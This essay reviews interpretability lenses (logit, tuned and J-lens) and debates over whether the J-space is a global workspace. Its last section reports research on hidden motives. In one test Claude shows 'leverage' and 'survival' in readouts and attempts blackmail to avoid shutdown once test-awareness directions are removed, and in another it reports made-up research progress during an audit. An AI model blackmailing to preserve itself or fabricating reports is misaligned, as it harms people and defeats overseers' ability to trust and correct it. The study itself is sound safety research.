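Belrose and colleagues' betting objection to the logit lens resembles a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to someone but together guarantee a loss, and accepting such a set is a sign of incoherent beliefs.

Suppose the layer-10 readout gives "however" a probability of 1% on average, and the model's final output gives it 3%. Someone who held the readout as a belief would sell, for 1 cent on average, a ticket that pays $1 if the model writes "however" at a given position. A gambler who bought a ticket at every position would get back 3 cents per ticket on average, making about $20 per 1,000 positions without reading the text.

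If $q_\ell$ is the belief at layer $\ell$ and $p$ is the final output, coherence requires that for every word $v$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(v)\,\big|\,q_\ell\big] = q_\ell(v).$$

If a trajectory is coherent, then among all the positions where the belief gives a word 30%, the final output must also give it 30% on average. Averaging both sides over every context gives $\bar p = \bar q_\ell$, so a coherent trajectory has zero bias. The logit lens has several bits of bias on GPT-Neo, so its trajectory there can't be read as a rational belief being updated. This argument doesn't establish whether the bias comes from the model or the lens, but Belrose and colleagues attribute it to the lens.

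But a lens with zero bias can still be incoherent. A lens that swaps the outputs of two equally common contexts has no bias, but a gambler could profit by betting against it whenever it is confident. A lens can also be coherent while decoding nothing. The constant lens, which always gives the model's average output, satisfies the equation exactly. Its readout matches the beliefs of someone who knows how often the model uses each word but hasn't seen the text.

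The tuned lens has a related problem. Distillation minimises the average KL divergence from the final output, and the best possible decoder for that goal gives $\mathbb{E}[p \mid h_\ell]$, the average final output among all contexts that share the state. This average satisfies the coherence equation whatever the network is doing, so a sufficiently flexible translator would satisfy it even on the states of a randomly initialised model. An unbiased trajectory may therefore describe what a well-informed forecaster would predict from each state, and the model itself may not compute that prediction. Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment comes closer to testing the model because it checked the readouts against the effect of an edit.

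### Early answers that later layers overwrite

Accuracy can fall with depth, which we generally wouldn't expect if every layer improved the same guess. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models worked examples with either correct or false labels and decoded the intermediate layers. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, but after a critical layer it fell steadily when the labels were false. They found attention heads in late layers that copy the false labels, and removing these heads reduced the drop in accuracy. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens and saw the same early peak in accuracy in several models.

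A language model's task is to predict text, and after several false labels, another false label is a sensible prediction. The late layers may be improving the prediction of the next word while making the answer less true. The change across layers could then still be an inference, but about how the text will continue rather than about the facts. A shift from a correct answer to a false one therefore does not necessarily show that the model knew the answer and then abandoned it.

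That explanation doesn't apply to character counting, because nothing in the prompt favours a wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". They balanced 10,000 prompts across the answers 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered with one fixed number, typically 1. Yet linear probes could recover character-level information from early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count, but a few late components then suppress it, chiefly the multi-layer perceptrons of the last two layers.

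The three kinds of evidence support this claim to different degrees. The probes' training and test data share no words, so a probe can't succeed by memorising the count for each word. But a linear probe can still add up separate features. If a state records an "i" near the start of the word and another near the end, the probe can output two even if the model never summed them.

Datta and colleagues also use the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus the probability of the correct one. This gap can grow without anything being overwritten. Suppose a middle layer gives both "1" and "2" a probability of 0.001, and the final layer gives them 0.55 and 0.25. The gap widens from 0 to 0.30, although the correct answer, "2", has become 250 times more likely. To avoid such problems, they also measure the difference between the answers' scores before the softmax.

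The patching experiments are the most informative. They pair a clean prompt (the number of a's in "apple") with a corrupted one (the number of a's in "ada"), copy one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how far the clean prompt's answer recovers. A negative result means that the component works against the correct count. A general preference for "1" can't easily explain a negative result, because a component that favours "1" on every prompt would write much the same thing in both runs and give a result of about zero. However, the experiments include only pairs where the model's final scores on the clean prompt already favoured the correct count over the average of the wrong ones. The patching therefore shows how components oppose an answer that the model leans towards, and is only indirect evidence about the prompts where the model gets the count wrong.

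The early common-word guesses that Gupta and colleagues describe fit the idea of refinement better. Later layers replace about 80% of them, but this is less of a reversal than it sounds, because any uncertain early readout should have a high replacement rate, including one that consists only of the decoder's averages. For example, if an early readout ranks "the" first with a probability of 8%, a coherent forecaster would expect some other word to turn out right 92% of the time.

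### Words the model is ready to report

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words in a J-lens trajectory name concepts that the model is in a position to put into words and also reasons with, rather than being guesses at the next word. Their view is inspired by global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many specialised brain processes can use. Their claim is only about function, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

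The clearest evidence comes from a task in which Claude thinks of a sport and then names it. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" in its internal state changed its answer to "Rugby". Claude may have been reporting the concept in that state, but the edit may have done little more than change the word it was about to say.

In another experiment, the researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They then added the lens direction for one word, such as "lightning", to Claude's activations on the user's message. In most trials Claude named the implanted word, but only at the point in its reply where it described the thought, so the direction made the word available without forcing Claude to say it.

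Claude can also hold a concept in its J-space (the part of its states that a few J-lens directions can describe) while writing something else. When researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", it copied the sentence, and the J-lens gave "orange" partway through "crookedly". This could be priming, since they found that mentioning a concept can have almost as strong an effect as an instruction to focus on it. Priming is a harder explanation to support for a second version, in which they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The J-lens gave "nine" and then "seven" in later layers, although neither number appears in the prompt or the output.

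To test whether Claude needs these representations, researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output words, so that the edit would not simply stop it from saying the answer. With the strongest version of the edit, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unedited Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school arithmetic problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which suggests that written steps can replace some of what the J-space otherwise holds.

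The division between reasoning and routine tasks doesn't fully explain which ones need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues include factual recall among the tasks that survive without it, but performance on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, fell sharply. They say they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space, so someone looking at a new prompt doesn't know whether the relevant computation would show up in the readout at all.

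### What the record leaves out

The J-space accounts for only a small part of what the hidden states contain. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state as a sum of J-lens directions, adding one direction at a time until the next improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers this took about 25 directions, which together explained at most 10% more of the variance than an equal number of random directions. The swap experiments showed that variance doesn't measure importance, but most of the state still never appears in the list of words.

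A readout can omit information that affects the model's answer. In one passage, the grammar required an adjective next, and Claude wrote "unacceptable". The J-lens didn't show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same text. Claude used the information in both cases, but it appeared in the readout only when Claude had to name the part of speech. The absence of a word from the readout is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

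Readouts miss some concepts too, because they can show only single tokens. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into single digits, so they have no token for twenty-two even if they have a direction for it. Readouts also don't show how concepts relate, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in one cell can't tell whether the model has connected them.

Experiments with lists show that the words in a readout can't be counted as separate thoughts. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the J-lens gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared among the top 25 within the first few items, including words Claude hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any given comma. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space represents the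 shared category through its members. So "whale" in a cell need not mean that Claude is thinking of a whale. Together with the neighbouring words, it may stand for something like "sea life".

The lens readouts from the first third of Claude's layers are mostly noise, either because these layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't decode what they hold. The readouts become meaningful at about layer 38, and an experiment that doesn't rely on the lens suggests that the model's processing does change there. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and measured how close each layer's state was to the state for either country alone. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed near the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

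This supports the idea that something in Claude settles at that depth, but it doesn't show that earlier layers have no concepts. The antonym experiment on Gemma suggests that they do, since the model used words that the J-lens ranked poorly at early layers. The boundary may also be less sharp in other models. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team found several overlapping bands of layers where Anthropic had found one clear middle block.

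### Answers that appear before the written reasoning

Chat models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers tend to take this text as the model's thinking. Zahedi and colleagues compared such text with lens readouts in Gemma-3-4B-it. They asked the model to reason step by step and checked whether the correct answer was already the top word in the residual stream before the model had written any reasoning. The correct answer ranked first for 89–92% of questions that required only retrieving a fact, and for 39–63% of questions that required several steps. Wrong answers included as distractors ranked first at most 5% of the time.

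A grid has many cells, so a word may reach the top of one by chance. The distractors control for this because they had the same opportunities as the right answers, and the gap between the two is too large to be explained by chance. The J-lens showed the answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens.

Gemma worked out the answers to ordering puzzles only as it wrote the final steps of its reasoning, which suggests that the written steps contributed to the result. For the other questions, it is less clear what the early answer means. The model may have settled on the answer and then written a justification for it, or it may have had a candidate answer that the reasoning then checked. The answer may also have been readable because the question strongly suggests it, without later layers using it. The "Texas" readout at the last token of the Dallas question showed that this last possibility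 is realistic.

To test whether the early answer guides the reasoning, one could swap it for another before the reasoning starts. If the model's written conclusion changed to match, the early answer would be guiding the reasoning. If the model still reached the original answer, the written steps could have produced it independently, or the edit could have been too weak.

Jia and Mu found a similar pattern with planted errors, which Gemma-2-9B ignored far more often on school arithmetic than on harder problems. Both studies suggest that models rely more on their written reasoning when a question is harder, although the studies used different models and questions.

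### Is the J-space a workspace?

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its claims. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, are the most enthusiastic. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they say a conscious machine would need to make selected information available for flexible use throughout the system and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first condition and shows early signs of the second, and they describe decoding its contents as a kind of "mind reading".

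They also list differences from the brain. The J-space seems to hold about 25 items, while estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. They suspect that many of the 25 are facets of one idea, which fits the list experiments. A transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass and, on their account, no body or lasting memory of events. An early draft of Anthropic's work did not show the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that they see in brains. The later experiment with blended country names partly addresses this.

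People often give sincere but invented explanations of their decisions, and earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. So even if the J-space supplies the concepts a model reports, it need not record the process behind the model's answers.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious. They divide Anthropic's conclusion into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

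| Claim | What it requires | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning | strong support |
| Privileged stream | These representations form a unified whole | some signs, not yet convincing |
| Global workspace | The stream connects specialised modules and sends all of them the same content | may not hold, even for the human brain |

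The first claim is enough to justify reading a word in a grid as the name of a concept that the model can use. Reading a sequence of words as a train of thought requires something like the second, because earlier contents should influence later ones. The fact that 21, 42 and 49 appear in order is some evidence of this influence. But even if the representations that help with arithmetic and those that help with creative writing became available through unrelated mechanisms, the lens would show both as if they were parts of one stream.

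Butlin and colleagues also note that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on later words, so their wide effects inside the model aren't very surprising. They give more weight to evidence of shared mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small group of attention heads, the top 1%, carries J-space content between tokens. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which Claude reported an implanted concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it. Butlin and colleagues still find the evidence inconclusive because it rests on averages and these heads might carry only parts of the J-space.

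Nanda accepts that models store intermediate variables in a "cognitive space" and that the J-lens approximates it, but he has no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. Zahedi and colleagues make the narrowest claim, that a heatmap shows only what a vector decodes to. Gurgurov and colleagues said much the same about their romanised words. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's best cases include swaps, which directly test whether the model uses what was decoded. The disagreement is mostly about cells that nobody has edited, which are nearly all the cells in an ordinary grid.

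### Looking for hidden motives

This question matters in practice when researchers use readouts to look for intentions that a model doesn't state. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read company emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Before Claude had written anything, the J-lens gave "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words that mark the scenario as artificial, the share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

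Nanda is wary of this result because the edit also makes Claude less likely to write words such as "fake". If Claude doesn't write that the scenario is a test, it can't use that sentence in later reasoning, so the effect may come from the text rather than from an unspoken thought. He still expects some real effect, because no unedited run led to blackmail, even among those that didn't mention a test.

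There were about 52 such runs. If all that mattered was whether Claude wrote down its suspicion, about 7% of them should have ended in attempted blackmail, as in the edited runs. That would be nearly four attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This is evidence against a purely textual explanation, though the calculation treats the runs as independent and they came from only six prompts.

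Nanda finds another case more impressive. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them and reported made-up research progress. The J-lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" inside the search results, which suggests that Claude had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Nanda says he would not have thought of that explanation himself. He expects the J-lens to help generate hypotheses but also to produce many false positives, and he wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation.

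A grid contains so many words that false positives are likely. A transcript of 1,000 tokens, read at 25 layers with ten words per cell, gives 250,000 words. If one word in 10,000 looked alarming by chance, a reader would find 25. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout can also miss cases. A harmful behavior that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as the choice of an adjective did.

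Even a word that appears reliably can be hard to interpret. The researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept appeared in the readouts anyway. The word "damn" also appeared, in 82% of trials with the finished model and 30% with the version from before its training as an assistant. "Damn" never appeared when they told either model to think about the concept. They tentatively interpret the word as Claude noticing its own failure, but they say it may be a response to the instruction itself. Claude failed to suppress the concept in nearly every trial, so there were few successes to compare. In their other tests, telling Claude to ignore a concept sometimes kept it out of the readout. If "damn" appeared in those tests only when the concept did, their interpretation would be much more convincing.
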